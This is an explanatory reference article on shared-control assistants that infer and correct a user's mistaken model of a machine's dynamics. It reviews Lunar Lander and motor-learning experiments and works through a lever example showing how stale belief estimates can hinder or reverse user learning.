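# When users learn while an assistant corrects for their mistaken model of a system

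## How does an assistant correct for a user's mistaken model of a system?

Shared autonomy, or shared control, is an arrangement in which a person and a partly autonomous machine operate something together: a cursor on a screen, a robotic arm, a drone. The person supplies the purpose and some of the steering, and software supplies the rest. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review the field and give a common way of combining the two, a weighted sum:

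final command = (1 − w) × user's command + w × machine's command

The weight w sets the machine's share of control, from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Many systems raise w as their estimate of the user's goal becomes more certain.

Help based on a confident guess about a user's intent can make the user do worse. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026) tested a robot whose authority depended only on the software's confidence in its estimate of the user's intent. People completed 44% of tasks with that help, compared with 83% when they controlled the robot by hand. When the researchers also took account of how reliable the robot's own movements were, people completed 92%.

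A user can have a clear goal and still give the wrong command because they misunderstand what the command does. Reddy (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, imagines an operator who flies a camera drone by joystick in search of a herd of animals. The operator may misjudge where the drone is, which is an error of perception, or may know where it is but misjudge how it will move when they push the joystick forward. An assistant that knew about the second kind of error could offset it without taking over the flying or knowing where the herd is.

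The *state* of a system is the parts of its present condition that affect what happens next, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. The *dynamics* is the rule for how the state changes in response to an action, and the user's belief about that rule is their *internal model*. This belief need not be conscious. Someone who brakes too late on ice has a belief about how tyres behave on ice, even if they couldn't put it into words. A *reward* is a number that scores how well an outcome serves the task. For example, the task "land between the flags" becomes a large positive reward for landing there and a large negative one for crashing.

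### One lever

The smallest possible case has a single lever. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment.

A user controls a machine with a lever. A command u moves the machine a distance g·u, where g is the lever's gain. The true gain is g = 2, but the user believes it is b = 1. To move the machine a distance d, the user gives the command u = d/b, which would be correct if the gain were b. For d = 3, the command is 3 and the machine travels 6. As long as the user's belief stays the same, the machine will travel twice as far as intended, whatever the distance.

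An assistant sits between the lever and the machine. It knows the true gain, g, and keeps a *belief estimate*, e, its current guess at the user's believed gain, b. When the user sends a command u, the assistant infers that they expected the machine to travel e·u, and it sends the command that produces that distance, e·u/g. With g = 2, e = 1 and u = 3, the inferred distance is 3, the corrected command is 1.5, and the machine travels 3.

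In general, the machine now travels e·u = (e/b)·d, which equals d exactly when e = b. Because the assistant knows the machine's true gain, that gain cancels out, and whether the user gets the right distance depends only on whether the assistant is right about the gain the user believes the machine has.

The user's belief about the machine is still wrong, but the user is now operating the *assisted system*, which is the machine together with the assistant's corrections. This system has a gain of 1, as the user supposed the machine did. If the assistant makes these corrections without telling the user, it is practising *silent compensation*.

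### From actions to beliefs

The lever example does not explain where e comes from. An assistant that sees only a command of 3 cannot tell whether the user wants a distance of 3 and believes the gain is 1, or wants 6 and believes the gain is 2, because both lead to the same command. If the assistant knows that the target was at 3, it can divide that distance by the command to get b = 1. So the assistant needs to watch the user do some tasks whose goals it already knows.

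Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this into a method for systems with many states and complicated dynamics. Their method builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning techniques ordinarily assume that both the person and the machine know the true dynamics, and attribute the person's mistakes to random noise or a known bias. Reddy and colleagues instead took the reward as given on a set of training tasks and solved for the dynamics that the user seemed to have in mind. Their central assumption is that the user acts close to optimally under this internal model, even if the actions turn out badly in reality.

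To use that assumption they needed a formula for how a user picks actions. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the user expects from taking action a in state s and carrying on sensibly afterwards. The probability that the user picks a is then

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. An action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Inferior actions keep some probability, which leaves room for slips, and this is why the literature calls these values "soft".

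The Q-values in turn depend on what the user thinks will happen next. The soft Bellman equation expresses this:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) ], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of ending up in the next state s′, γ discounts later rewards, and E is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under the dynamics T. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the true dynamics for T, but this method uses the user's internal model of them, and the whole approach depends on that substitution. Changing T changes the Q-values and therefore the predicted actions, so recorded actions carry information about T.

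Fitting then means a search. Reddy and colleagues looked for the T, and the set of Q-values for each training task, that made the recorded actions as probable as possible while obeying the Bellman equation. The tasks have separate Q-values because their rewards differ, but they share one T, since the user brings the same beliefs to each. In the actual computation the researchers replaced the strict requirement with a penalty on any violation of the equation, and minimised the total by gradient descent. (One of the referees complained that this makes the "constraint" just another cost. Fair enough, but it is a common way to make such problems tractable.)

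Standard methods for learning dynamics from data need examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. A recording of the machine contains plenty of these for learning the true dynamics, but it doesn't contain the next state that the user *expected*, which the methods would need to learn the user's model.

As with the lever, many internal models can explain the same actions. If a user practises on a single landing site, the fitted model may be one in which the user believes every button leads straight to that site, which would make any action look sensible. Reddy and colleagues had two remedies. One was to collect play on several tasks, since a belief that every button leads to site A cannot explain the actions of someone trying to reach site B. The other was to allow the internal model to predict only outcomes that some real action could produce. They also say that the method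 can in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct internal model too hard to find. In simulation, a rival algorithm that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than random but much worse than theirs.

### From beliefs to corrections

With a fitted internal model in hand, the assistant can help on tasks whose goals it does not know. It takes the user's current state and action, computes which next state the user was expecting, and executes the action that comes closest to producing that state in reality. In symbols, if the user gives action a_user in state s, the assistant executes

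a = argmin over a′ of KL( T_user(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a′) )

T_user is the fitted internal model and T_real is the true dynamics. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero when the two are identical. "Argmin" picks the available action with the smallest divergence. For the lever, the command u moves the machine by e·u under T_user, and a command v moves it by g·v under T_real. The two match when v = e·u/g, which is the same correction as before. A real machine may have no action that matches exactly, in which case the user gets the closest one.

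With this method, the user makes every decision about where to go, one step at a time, and the assistant only translates the user's inputs. The weighted sum, by contrast, requires the software to have an idea of where the user is heading, because it pulls the controls in that direction.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set and then compare with what the algorithm inferred. One simulated user moved around a grid of 49 squares with the direction buttons scrambled in its internal model, so it might press "left" expecting to move in another direction. The algorithm recovered the scramble well when it was the same everywhere, but less well when it varied from square to square. Another simulated user steered a point through open space. It believed that the keys set the point's velocity and that there was no inertia, but the keys actually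 set the point's acceleration. Without assistance, this user swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly recovered the physics the user believed in, and with assistance the user tended to go straight to the target.

### Lunar Lander

Testing people is harder, because nobody can look up what they believe. Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The 12 participants (nine men and three women, average age 24) learned the rules, practiced for 9 to 18 episodes, and then played 45 episodes without assistance and 45 with it. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks, so each participant provided five unassisted demonstrations per site.

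The researchers had a program that ran the game with seven adjustable settings, such as engine power and game speed, but no equation for its physics. They drew 100 random combinations of settings and looked for the mixture of these versions of the game that made the participants' play look most sensible. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The best-fitting internal model was a game that runs slower than the real one, with weaker forces and gentler motion. This agrees with how people crashed, since they played as though gravity were weaker than it is.

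With assistance built on this model, participants landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. F compares the difference that assistance makes with the leftover variation among participants, and would tend to be near 1 if assistance did nothing. The lander's average speed fell by 30%. Participants also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, and the quick switching between thrusters helped them hold the lander steady.

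These are big effects for 12 people. However, the study compared the assistance with no help at all, so it doesn't show whether correcting beliefs is better than the usual blending of commands. It also doesn't directly confirm that the players *believed* the game was slow. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a human player's true internal model is unknown, and that they trust the fitted one because assistance based on it helped.

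Errors with other causes can produce the same fit. In the reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, a referee asked whether errors might come purely from an inability to choose the right action under real-time pressure. The question was about the grid experiments, where it is easy to answer because the users were simulated and their beliefs were wrong by design. It is a stronger objection for Lunar Lander. The algorithm might well mistake a player who understands the physics perfectly but is slow at the controls for one who expects a slow game.

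The player might instead know the physics but find it too demanding to plan with. Reddy and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) develops it formally. In its model, a person with limited mental resources acts in the full task but plans with "construed" dynamics, a simplified version that is easier to solve. Which explanation is true hardly matters for correcting commands, because the assistant needs a model that predicts what the user was trying to bring about. A model of a slower game can do this whether the user believes the game is slower, simplifies it to plan, or is slow at the controls. The explanation matters more for predicting what practice will change.

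### The stationarity assumption

The *stationarity assumption* is that the user's internal model or behaviour does not change during assistance. Everything so far has treated the internal model as fixed, and Reddy and colleagues explicitly assume that "the user's internal dynamics model is stationary". They consider this reasonable for problems like operating robots remotely, when the user has already practised for a while and "still finds it unintuitive or difficult to control". The idea is that the fast early learning is over by then and the remaining error is persistent.

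This is plausible for some users, since plenty of people have driven for decades and still misjudge ice. But the reason given applies to practice before the fit. It applies little to practice afterwards, when the user operates an assisted system that responds differently from the one they practised on, and may be learning from it.

The study's design shows that participants were expected to learn. The order of the two conditions was counterbalanced, so some participants played with assistance first and others without, and the stated reason was to avoid "the confounding effect of humans learning to play the game better over time". This is good experimental practice, because if everyone had played unassisted first, any skill they gained would have counted as a benefit of assistance. Counterbalancing protects the comparison by spreading such gains over both conditions, but it does not prevent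 learning or test whether participants' internal models stayed the same.

It also created a practical problem, because a participant who starts with assistance has no unassisted play yet to fit a model to. Reddy and colleagues therefore assisted each participant using a model fitted to the pooled unassisted play of all earlier participants. After each participant finished both conditions, the researchers fitted a model to that person's own unassisted play and verified that it was the same as the one they had used.

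That check is the closest the study comes to evidence for stationarity. Some of those participants had already played 45 assisted episodes before giving their unassisted demonstrations, and the fit still gave the same model, so perhaps their beliefs had barely changed. But the session was short, and the fit was coarse. It chose among 100 sampled versions of the game, and one setting almost entirely determined the choice, so it could have missed a modest change in a player's beliefs.

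The first NIPS referee noted in passing that the method "can not handle changing beliefs". Four years later, Reddy still assumed in his thesis that users' beliefs stay fixed. He made a similar assumption for a second assistant, which changes what users see instead of what they do (for instance, it exaggerates the lander's tilt on the screen). He assumed that users do not change how they interpret the display, or how they act, once this assistant steps in. He adds that if they do adapt, "this tends to improve performance, rather than hurt it". He presents this as what happens in practice, and it may well be true of the tasks he studied. But in a later chapter, on a third assistant that learns by trial and error, he writes that users will adapt to the robot's interface and that modelling this explicitly may improve the assistant's training.

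Under the stationarity assumption, b in the lever example is 1 today and will still be 1 next month, so an assistant can fit e = 1 once and keep using it. If b changes, that e becomes a *stale estimate*, which was right when the assistant fitted it but no longer matches the user.

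## What does the user learn while the assistant is correcting?

A user's belief about a machine changes when the machine does something they didn't expect. The unassisted user pushes the lever 3, expects the machine to travel 3, and sees it travel 6. After a few trials like that, most people would push less. This is *error-driven learning*, in which a person predicts an outcome, sees how far off the prediction was, and adjusts to make the next error smaller.

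An assistant changes what the machine does, so it also changes the errors that the user learns from.

### A model of learning from error

Most models of this learning share an equation with two terms, which Ingram, Flanagan and Wolpert (2013), in *Context-Dependent Decay of Motor Memories during Skill Acquisition*, set out before testing one of its assumptions. In its simplest form it is

x(n+1) = A·x(n) + B·error(n)

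Here x(n) is how far the person has adapted by trial n. If a force pushes someone's arm sideways, x could be the share of that force they cancel in advance, from 0 to 1. The error is then the share they don't cancel, 1 − x(n). A is the *retention factor*, the fraction of the adaptation that carries over from one trial to the next, which is always below 1. B is the *learning rate*, the fraction of the error that the person corrects by the next trial.

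Someone who has not yet adapted experiences the whole force as error and learns quickly. As they adapt, the error shrinks and they have more to forget, until each trial's learning only replaces what they forget. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) includes simulations with A = 0.99 and B = 0.013. With those values, adaptation levels off when the person cancels about 57% of the force, however long they practise.

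An assistant is meant to remove errors, but if the error stays at zero, the second term is also zero and only forgetting is left.

### Reaching through a force field

*Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994) reports the standard experiment on this kind of learning. Eight people held the handle of a robot arm and used it to move a cursor to targets 10 cm away. The robot's motors pushed on the hand with a force that depended on how fast the hand was moving. The force was strong in the middle of the reach but absent before it began, so nobody could feel it in advance. At first the force pushed people's hands off course, and their paths ended in a hook back towards the target. Over the course of 1,000 reaches, the paths straightened until they looked much like ordinary ones.

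A straight path doesn't reveal what someone has learned, since they could get one by stiffening their arm. So in each block of 250 reaches, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi switched the force off for 24 reaches chosen at random, and hid the cursor. A stiff arm would have gone straight, but people's hands swerved in roughly the mirror image of their early errors, because they were cancelling a force that was no longer there. This swerve, which researchers call an *aftereffect*, grew with practice.

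The participants did not seem aware of any of this. Some reported an intense sense of effort in the first 250 reaches, and by the end many said they no longer felt the force. They also showed aftereffects in a part of the workspace where they had never encountered the force, so they had learned something more general than which push to make in each place. The lever's user could likewise revise their belief about the gain without noticing.

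It is now less certain that people learn the force itself. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, tested the mirror-image prediction directly and found the mirroring absent, or much weaker than the models require. They think people may learn to aim at a shifted target instead. The argument about assistance holds on either account, because it depends only on people adapting to the forces they practise with. The difference matters more for an assistant that fits an internal model to someone's actions, because that model might actually describe where the person has learned to aim.

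### Holding the error at zero

In *Persistence of Motor Adaptation During Constrained, Multi-Joint, Arm Movements*, Scheidt, Reinkensmeyer and colleagues (2000) tested what keeps an adaptation going by training 11 people in a force field and then removing it under two conditions. In one, the hand could move freely, so people made the usual aftereffect errors and quickly lost the adaptation. In the other, the robot simulated a mechanical channel that kept the hand on a straight path whatever the person did. People kept pushing sideways with large forces that were no longer useful, and these forces faded much more slowly. In *The Decay of Motor Memories Is Independent of Context Change Detection*, Brennan and Smith (2015) reported a loss of about half over 150 trials in a channel like this.

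The channel is an *error clamp*, a device that holds the error at zero whatever the person does. A perfect assistant has the same effect on the outcome. In both cases a wrong push still produces a good movement, so the person has no reason to push differently.

Smith and colleagues used a clamp to show that people learn through at least two processes at once. Their 14 participants practised in one force field, then made 15 reaches in the opposite field, which was enough to cancel the visible adaptation. When the researchers then turned on the clamp, the force participants had learned first came back over the next 10 to 20 reaches, then slowly faded. If they had learned through a single process, they should have kept producing no sideways force, since they had nothing left to forget.

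A model with a fast process and a slow one, each following the equation above, accounts for this. In the best fit, the fast process corrects 21% of an error in one trial but keeps 59% of its adaptation from each trial to the next. The slow process corrects 2% of the error and keeps 99.2%. The brief exposure to the opposite field mostly trains the fast process, which masks what the slow process has learned without erasing it. With the error at zero, the fast process's adaptation fades within a few trials and the older learning reappears.

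A user's belief can change even while the outcomes are perfect. To keep this user's error at zero, an assistant would have to keep revising its estimate of that belief.

Researchers disagree about why adaptation fades in a clamp. One proposal, from Vaswani and Shadmehr, is that what people have learned is stable until they notice that the situation has changed. They might well notice a channel, because suddenly every reach is dead straight. Brennan and Smith tested this by varying the channel's direction slightly from reach to reach, to match the natural scatter of people's movements late in training. The adaptation faded just as much (F(1,76) = 0.13, p = 0.72), and they concluded that the decay is a built-in feature of this kind of learning. (Smith and Shadmehr, who wrote the 2006 paper together, had ended up on opposite sides.)

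Other experiments suggest that the decay is not built in. *Persistence of adaptation*, a paper on reaching with altered visual feedback, reports little loss once people can no longer detect a mismatch between where they see their hand and where they feel it. In *Online Visual Feedback during Error-Free Channel Trials Leads to Active Unlearning*, Lago-Rodriguez and Miall (2016) studied 45 people and found that adaptation faded faster when participants could watch their movements in the channel. They think participants were responding to a gap between the path they predicted and the path they saw. If they are right, an error clamp removes the error relative to the target but can leave some *prediction* error, and people keep learning from it.

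The lever is a simpler example than the channel. If the assistant corrects fully and its estimate is accurate, the machine travels exactly as far as the user wanted and predicted. The experiments don't show whether the user's belief would then stay the same or move back towards the one they started with, but it wouldn't become more accurate in either case.

If the belief does slide back, the user probably loses mainly the skill they are using at the time. Ingram and colleagues had people rotate a virtual object while trying to hold its handle still. After people had adapted to the object at one orientation, the researchers gave them blocks of 20 clamped trials at various orientations, then retested them at the original one. Performance suffered most when the clamped trials had been at the original orientation, and much less when they had been at distant ones. By analogy, a drone pilot who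 always has perfect help with landing would lose some of their feel for landing but little for anything else.

### The assisted lever

So far the lever's assistant has replaced the user's command entirely. Suppose that it now makes only a share α of the correction, from α = 0 (no help) to α = 1 (full correction). It sends the machine

(1 − α)·u + α·(e·u/g)

The machine multiplies this by its true gain, g, and travels [αe + (1 − α)g]·u. The assisted system therefore has a gain of

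αe + (1 − α)g

This is the gain the user experiences. With g = 2, e = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 1.5, so a push of 3 moves the machine by 4.5.

The user expects a gain of b. Each trial, they move their belief by a fraction η of the difference between the gain they experienced and the gain they expected:

new b = b + η·[αe + (1 − α)g − b]

This is the standard model without any forgetting, and η is the learning rate.

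With full correction (α = 1) and an accurate estimate (e = b), the bracket is zero, so the user makes no errors and learns nothing. After a thousand trials they still believe the gain is 1, and if the assistance then fails, they will send the machine twice as far as they meant to.

With partial correction, suppose that the assistant tracks the user's belief perfectly, so that e equals b on every trial even as b changes. The bracket becomes (1 − α)(g − b). The user experiences only the uncorrected share of their mistake, and the gap between their belief and the truth shrinks each trial by the factor

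1 − η(1 − α)

The table gives the results for η = 0.2. The last column adds forgetting, so on each trial the user loses 1% of what they have learned (A = 0.99). All the values are calculations made for this reference, not experimental data.

| Share corrected, α | Gap left after each trial | Trials to halve the gap | Belief settles at, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | about 3 | 1.95 |
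| 0.5 | 90% | about 7 | 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 98% | about 34 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 100% | never | 1 |

If the user doesn't forget, help only delays learning. A user with 90% correction needs eleven times as many trials as one with no help, but with enough practice they can still get as close as they like to the true gain of 2. If the user does forget, the small errors left by heavy correction may not teach them enough to make up for what they lose. At α = 0.9, their believed gain stalls at 1.67 however long they practise, and they would overshoot by 20% without help.

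Suppose the assistant fitted its estimate once, at e = 1, and never revises it. With α = 0.5, the assisted gain is fixed at 1.5. The user learns this as fast as an unassisted user would learn the true gain, halving the difference in about three trials, and settles on b = 1.5. From then on they hit every target. For example, they push 2 when they want the machine to travel 3. When the assistance is switched off, the same push moves it 4, a third too far.

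This would not show up in the assisted trials. The user has formed a correct belief about the system they were using, but that system included the assistant. A tracking assistant with the same α does worse by the usual measure. When its user reaches b = 1.5, the assisted gain has risen to 1.75, so a user who tries to travel 3 travels 3.5. But that leftover error keeps the user learning and, ignoring forgetting, brings b to 2.

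These calculations assume that the user has one belief about the lever and revises it after every surprise, but people can sometimes do better. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* (Forano and Franklin, 2020) describes how people can adapt to two opposing sets of dynamics at the same time if a suitable cue indicates which one applies. A user with a panel light that shows when the assistant is active might learn one gain for each setting and switch between them, but silent compensation provides no such cue.

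### Do users of real assistants adapt?

Most shared-control systems steer towards a guess at the user's goal instead of correcting the user's beliefs, which often makes the machine move in ways the user did not expect. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, note that these systems usually rely on the stationarity assumption when they infer the goal from the user's inputs. They argue that this assumption holds only if users ignore a machine that keeps behaving unexpectedly.

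Their first study used a computer game in which twenty-four people steered a spiked ball into drifting bubbles with the arrow keys. Each person played for one minute in each of three conditions, in varying order. The ball was hard to control by hand because it could cross the window in under a second. In the direct condition, the keys moved the ball. In the assisted condition, the ball followed the average of the player's command and the software's. In the "guided autonomy" condition, the software did all the steering and used the player's key presses only to help guess which bubble the player wanted.

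People popped more bubbles with each increase in help. After each game they described how they had played. Under direct control, 16 of the 24 described particular tricks, such as moving along diagonals, but only seven did so with assistance. The number who said they just steered in a general direction rose from three to ten, and some explained that the software would handle the fine movements. Under guided autonomy, ten people said they pressed keys more or less at random, and eight said they hardly pressed any keys.

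Asking people whether they changed their strategy encourages them to say yes, so the recorded key presses are better evidence. Aronson and Short added up how much each player's input changed direction over a game. The totals differed between every pair of conditions, in line with what the players described. Aronson and Short call this analysis exploratory, but the effect is large (F(2,46) = 19.44, p < 10⁻⁶).

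The random key presses show how a user's adaptation can make it harder for the software to infer what the user wants. After every press, the software raises its estimate of the probability that the player wants a bubble for which that press would be a sensible move. If a player presses keys at random because that seems to work, the presses give the software no useful information about which bubble the player wants. Players could still score this way because any bubble counted, but the same behavior would be a problem for a wheelchair user who needs to reach a particular door.

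For the second study, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway at a university and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of sweets. Participants steered the arm over a cup, pressed a button to start its descent, and could keep steering on the way down. The "assistance" had no information about the cups and pulled the arm towards three arbitrary points arranged in a triangle around them. At the baseline setting, it supplied half of the movement. The researchers kept data from 30 participants, who each had eight attempts in two sets of four.

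In the first set, people picked up a cup in 42 of 120 attempts (35%). The researchers then adjusted the difficulty for each person. The 16 weakest participants got a slower arm and a weaker pull, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The nine in the middle stayed at the baseline and succeeded in 16 of 36. For the five strongest, the arm moved faster and the misguided software supplied 80% of the movement, but they still succeeded in 10 of 20. Every participant picked up a cup at least once.

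Some participants said they had first moved the arm around to see how it responded. Others found positions where the arm would stay above a cup, which left them little to do during the descent. These positions arose from the combination of the arm and the software's pull. Nobody had designed them, and participants found them within a few minutes. That is hard to explain unless these participants had some grasp of the assisted system.

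The successes are weaker evidence than Aronson and Short suggest. They argue that someone who steered as if there were no assistance could not have done the task, so people must have adapted to it. But a person can resist a pull at half strength, at least some of the time, by pushing right whenever they see the arm drift left. They do not need to learn anything about why it drifts or form an internal model of the pull.

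Improvement with practice would be better evidence. Aronson and Short compared the first two attempts in each set with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, 13 had the same number and four had one fewer, an average gain of 0.3 successes (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.56). The gain is real but small, and people who had never used the arm before could have made it by getting used to the joystick. Aronson and Short did not try the stronger test from 1994, which would be to switch the pull off without warning and see whether the arm swerves the other way.

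The researchers also acknowledge that the tasks were simple enough to learn in minutes, that many people had watched others use the arm before their own turn, and that the easy setting left little room to improve. Still, the two studies together make it hard to assume that people steer the same way with and without help.

The results from the game and the cups bear less directly on an assistant that corrects beliefs, because the help in those cases made the machine *less* like what the user expected, which gave people something to notice. A good belief correction makes the machine behave more as the user expects. To the extent that it succeeds, it removes the errors that would have changed the user's mind, and so helps to make the stationarity assumption true. The assistant that Reddy and colleagues built for Lunar Lander was good but not perfect, so players still made errors, from which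 they could learn how the assisted game worked.

The studies also don't measure *unassisted skill*, which is how well someone performs without help. That would take an unassisted test after the assisted practice, and preferably a *retention test*, which is given some time after practice ends. Some players of the bubble game had their minute of direct control last, but the analysis compares the conditions, not the order in which people played them. The whole session took about 15 minutes, and some of what people learn in so short a time fades almost immediately. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation*, a one-minute pause significantly changed people's measured adaptation, which is consistent with a fast process that fades.

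People's descriptions of their strategy may be an especially poor guide to what learning will last. Research on motor learning, such as *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, distinguishes deliberate strategies from the implicit adaptation that occurs alongside them. A bubble player can stop mashing keys once someone tells them the software is off, but the reaches in the force field suggest that an expectation people don't know they have is harder to drop.

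## When does an out-of-date estimate of the user's belief do harm?

An accurate estimate of the user's belief can go out of date because users also learn from sources other than the assisted machine, and few assistants correct everything. When an assistant does correct fully from an accurate estimate, the user sees no errors on that machine to learn from.

### How users outgrow an estimate

Users may practise without help, either by switching the assistant off for an afternoon or by working with a similar machine that doesn't have one. People can learn quite strange controls this way. In *Distinct Roles of Directional and Positional Experience in De Novo Visuomotor Learning*, participants practised an unfamiliar way of steering a cursor, and their erratic early movements became more direct. The lever's user, who corrects a fifth of each error (η = 0.2), gets from b = 1 to b = 1.59 in four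 trials without help. If the assistant is then switched back on with e = 1, its estimate is out of date.

People change their commands even faster when they are told the truth. In *Imprecise perception of hand position during early motor adaptation*, researchers told people how to aim to counteract a rotation of the cursor, and the median error on the first reach was only about 2.5°. These people may well have kept their old expectations while using the strategy, but an assistant corrects commands, and their commands had changed at once.

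Partial correction also leaves the user something to learn from. With α = 0.5 and an estimate stuck at e = 1, the lever's user settles on b = 1.5 (see the previous section).

The user may also have been learning while the assistant recorded the data for its estimate. Suppose the lever's user makes ten unassisted pushes, and their believed gain rises from 1 to 1.89 by the end. An assistant that assumes one fixed belief will estimate roughly the average over the ten pushes, which is 1.55. The user's belief passed that value between the fourth and fifth pushes. On its first day of use, this assistant makes the machine stop 18% short, while the user would overshoot by only 6% without help.

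The Lunar Lander study had data that could have spanned a period of learning like this. Participants had at most 18 practice episodes before it began, and each participant's assistant relied on the pooled unassisted play of everyone who came before. That pool could mix newcomers with people who had just finished 45 assisted episodes. But nothing suggests that learning spoiled the result. The model fitted to each participant's own play matched the one the assistant had used, and Reddy and colleagues also asked participants whether they had improved over time. For unassisted play the average answer was 3.08 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, so most of them probably didn't feel that they were getting better while they produced the data. (With assistance the average was 5.83, though people who suddenly land more often might say that whether or not they have learned anything.)

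### When the correction is worse than no help

Suppose a user has fully learned the lever, so that b = g = 2, but the assistant still has e = 1. The user wants the machine to travel 3 and correctly pushes 1.5. The assistant infers that the user expected a distance of 1.5 and sends a command of 0.75, so the machine travels 1.5 instead of the 3 it would have travelled without the assistant.

The correction starts to do harm well before the user's belief is perfect. For any b between e and g, the corrected machine stops short of the distance d by

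d − (e/b)·d = d·(b − e)/b

and the uncorrected machine overshoots it by

(g/b)·d − d = d·(g − b)/b

The correction is worse than no help when the first error is larger, which means b − e > g − b, or

b > (e + g)/2

With e = 1 and g = 2, the threshold is 1.5, only halfway from the assistant's estimate to the truth. The user who practised for four trials without help is already past it.

| User's believed gain, b | Travel with the stale correction (target 3) | Travel without help (target 3) |
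|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 1.71 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

This threshold treats stopping 1 short as being as bad as going 1 too far. For a drone near a wall, stopping short is much safer, so the stale correction would stay preferable for longer. For a wheelchair halfway across a road, stopping short could be more dangerous, in which case the stale correction would stop being preferable sooner.

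If the assistant makes only a share α of the correction, the assisted gain αe + (1 − α)g replaces e in the threshold. At α = 0.5, the assisted gain is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 1.75. If a user has learned only from this assisted lever, their belief stops changing at 1.5, below the threshold, and they hit every target. The stale estimate therefore does no harm as long as nobody changes α.

But many shared-control systems do change their share of control, for instance when they become more certain of the user's goal. Suppose the lever's user learned with α = 0.25 and settled on b = 1.75. If the assistant then switches to full correction, still with e = 1, the machine stops 43% short. With no help, it would go 14% too far.

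### Teaching the old mistake back

The expert with b = 2 will start pushing harder than 1.5 because the machine stops halfway. They now experience a gain of 1 and learn from the error as they would from any other. With η = 0.2, their believed gain falls from 2 to 1.8, then 1.64, then 1.51, so in three trials they lose about half of what they had learned. After ten trials, their believed gain is 1.11. If the assistance then fails, the machine will go 5.4 when they want it to go 3.

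In records of the assisted trials, the user would seem to be learning to control the machine. It travels 1.5 on the first trial, 1.67 on the second, 1.83 on the third and 2.7 by the eleventh, close to the target of 3. But the assistant is restoring the mistake it was built to correct, so the estimate e = 1 is becoming accurate again.

Experiments on reaching support the idea that people lose an adaptation faster when it causes errors than when they see no errors. In *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation*, Kitago, Ryan and colleagues (2013) had 40 people learn, over 80 reaches, to compensate for a cursor that moved 30° off the direction of the hand. One group of ten then made 200 reaches with normal feedback, so their compensation now sent the cursor the wrong way, much as the stale assistant spoils the expert's correct pushes. Another group made 200 reaches in an error clamp,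 which showed them no errors. Both groups returned to where they had started, but the group with normal feedback did so significantly faster (t(9) = 7.86, p < 0.0001).

When the rotation came back, the clamp group relearned it no faster than they had learned it the first time. The normal-feedback group may have been somewhat faster (p = 0.06), and a group that had sat idle for 12 minutes was clearly faster. So the lever's user might recover lost skill more quickly than they first gained it, but the evidence is weak because each group had only ten people.

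The comparison with the lever is also imperfect. People in these experiments were going back to the way their hands had always worked, and Kitago and colleagues think unlearning consists of this return to habit. A user who has held a mistaken belief about a machine for a few weeks has less of a habit to go back to. Even for reaching, it isn't settled how much practice removes an adaptation. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* cites an earlier report that 40 normal reaches are enough, but its experiments also used 800 to be more certain.

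### Misread goals

A stale estimate also misleads the assistant about what the user wants. An expert who wants the machine to travel 6 pushes 3. With e = 1, the assistant infers that the user wants it to travel 3. If there is one shelf at 3 and another at 6, the assistant will conclude that the user is heading for the nearer shelf, and every further push of 3 will make it more certain.

Skilled users often give small commands because these are enough. In *Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback*, the cursor could move 1.33 times as far as the hand, so people needed to move the hand only 7.5 cm to reach a target 10 cm away. Software that assumed they still expected the cursor to move only as far as the hand would place the target at 7.5 cm instead of 10 cm.

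Users can see when a machine stops short and push again, but they may never find out about a wrong inference. If the software stores that inference as a reward for later tasks, the mistake can remain even after the out-of-date estimate that caused it has been updated.

Reddy and colleagues tested how far an inferred reward depends on the assumed belief. They used the same grid and simulated user with the scrambled buttons, but this time the algorithm had to infer the user's reward from the user's behaviour. They ran standard inverse reinforcement learning twice, once assuming, as is usual, that the user knew the true dynamics, and once using the internal model that their own method had already fitted. They then computed the best way to act under each inferred reward and measured how much true reward those actions earned. The inferred rewards were wrong under the usual assumption and accurate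 with the fitted internal model. The simulated user had the same false belief in both runs, so the difference must come from what the algorithm assumed about that belief.

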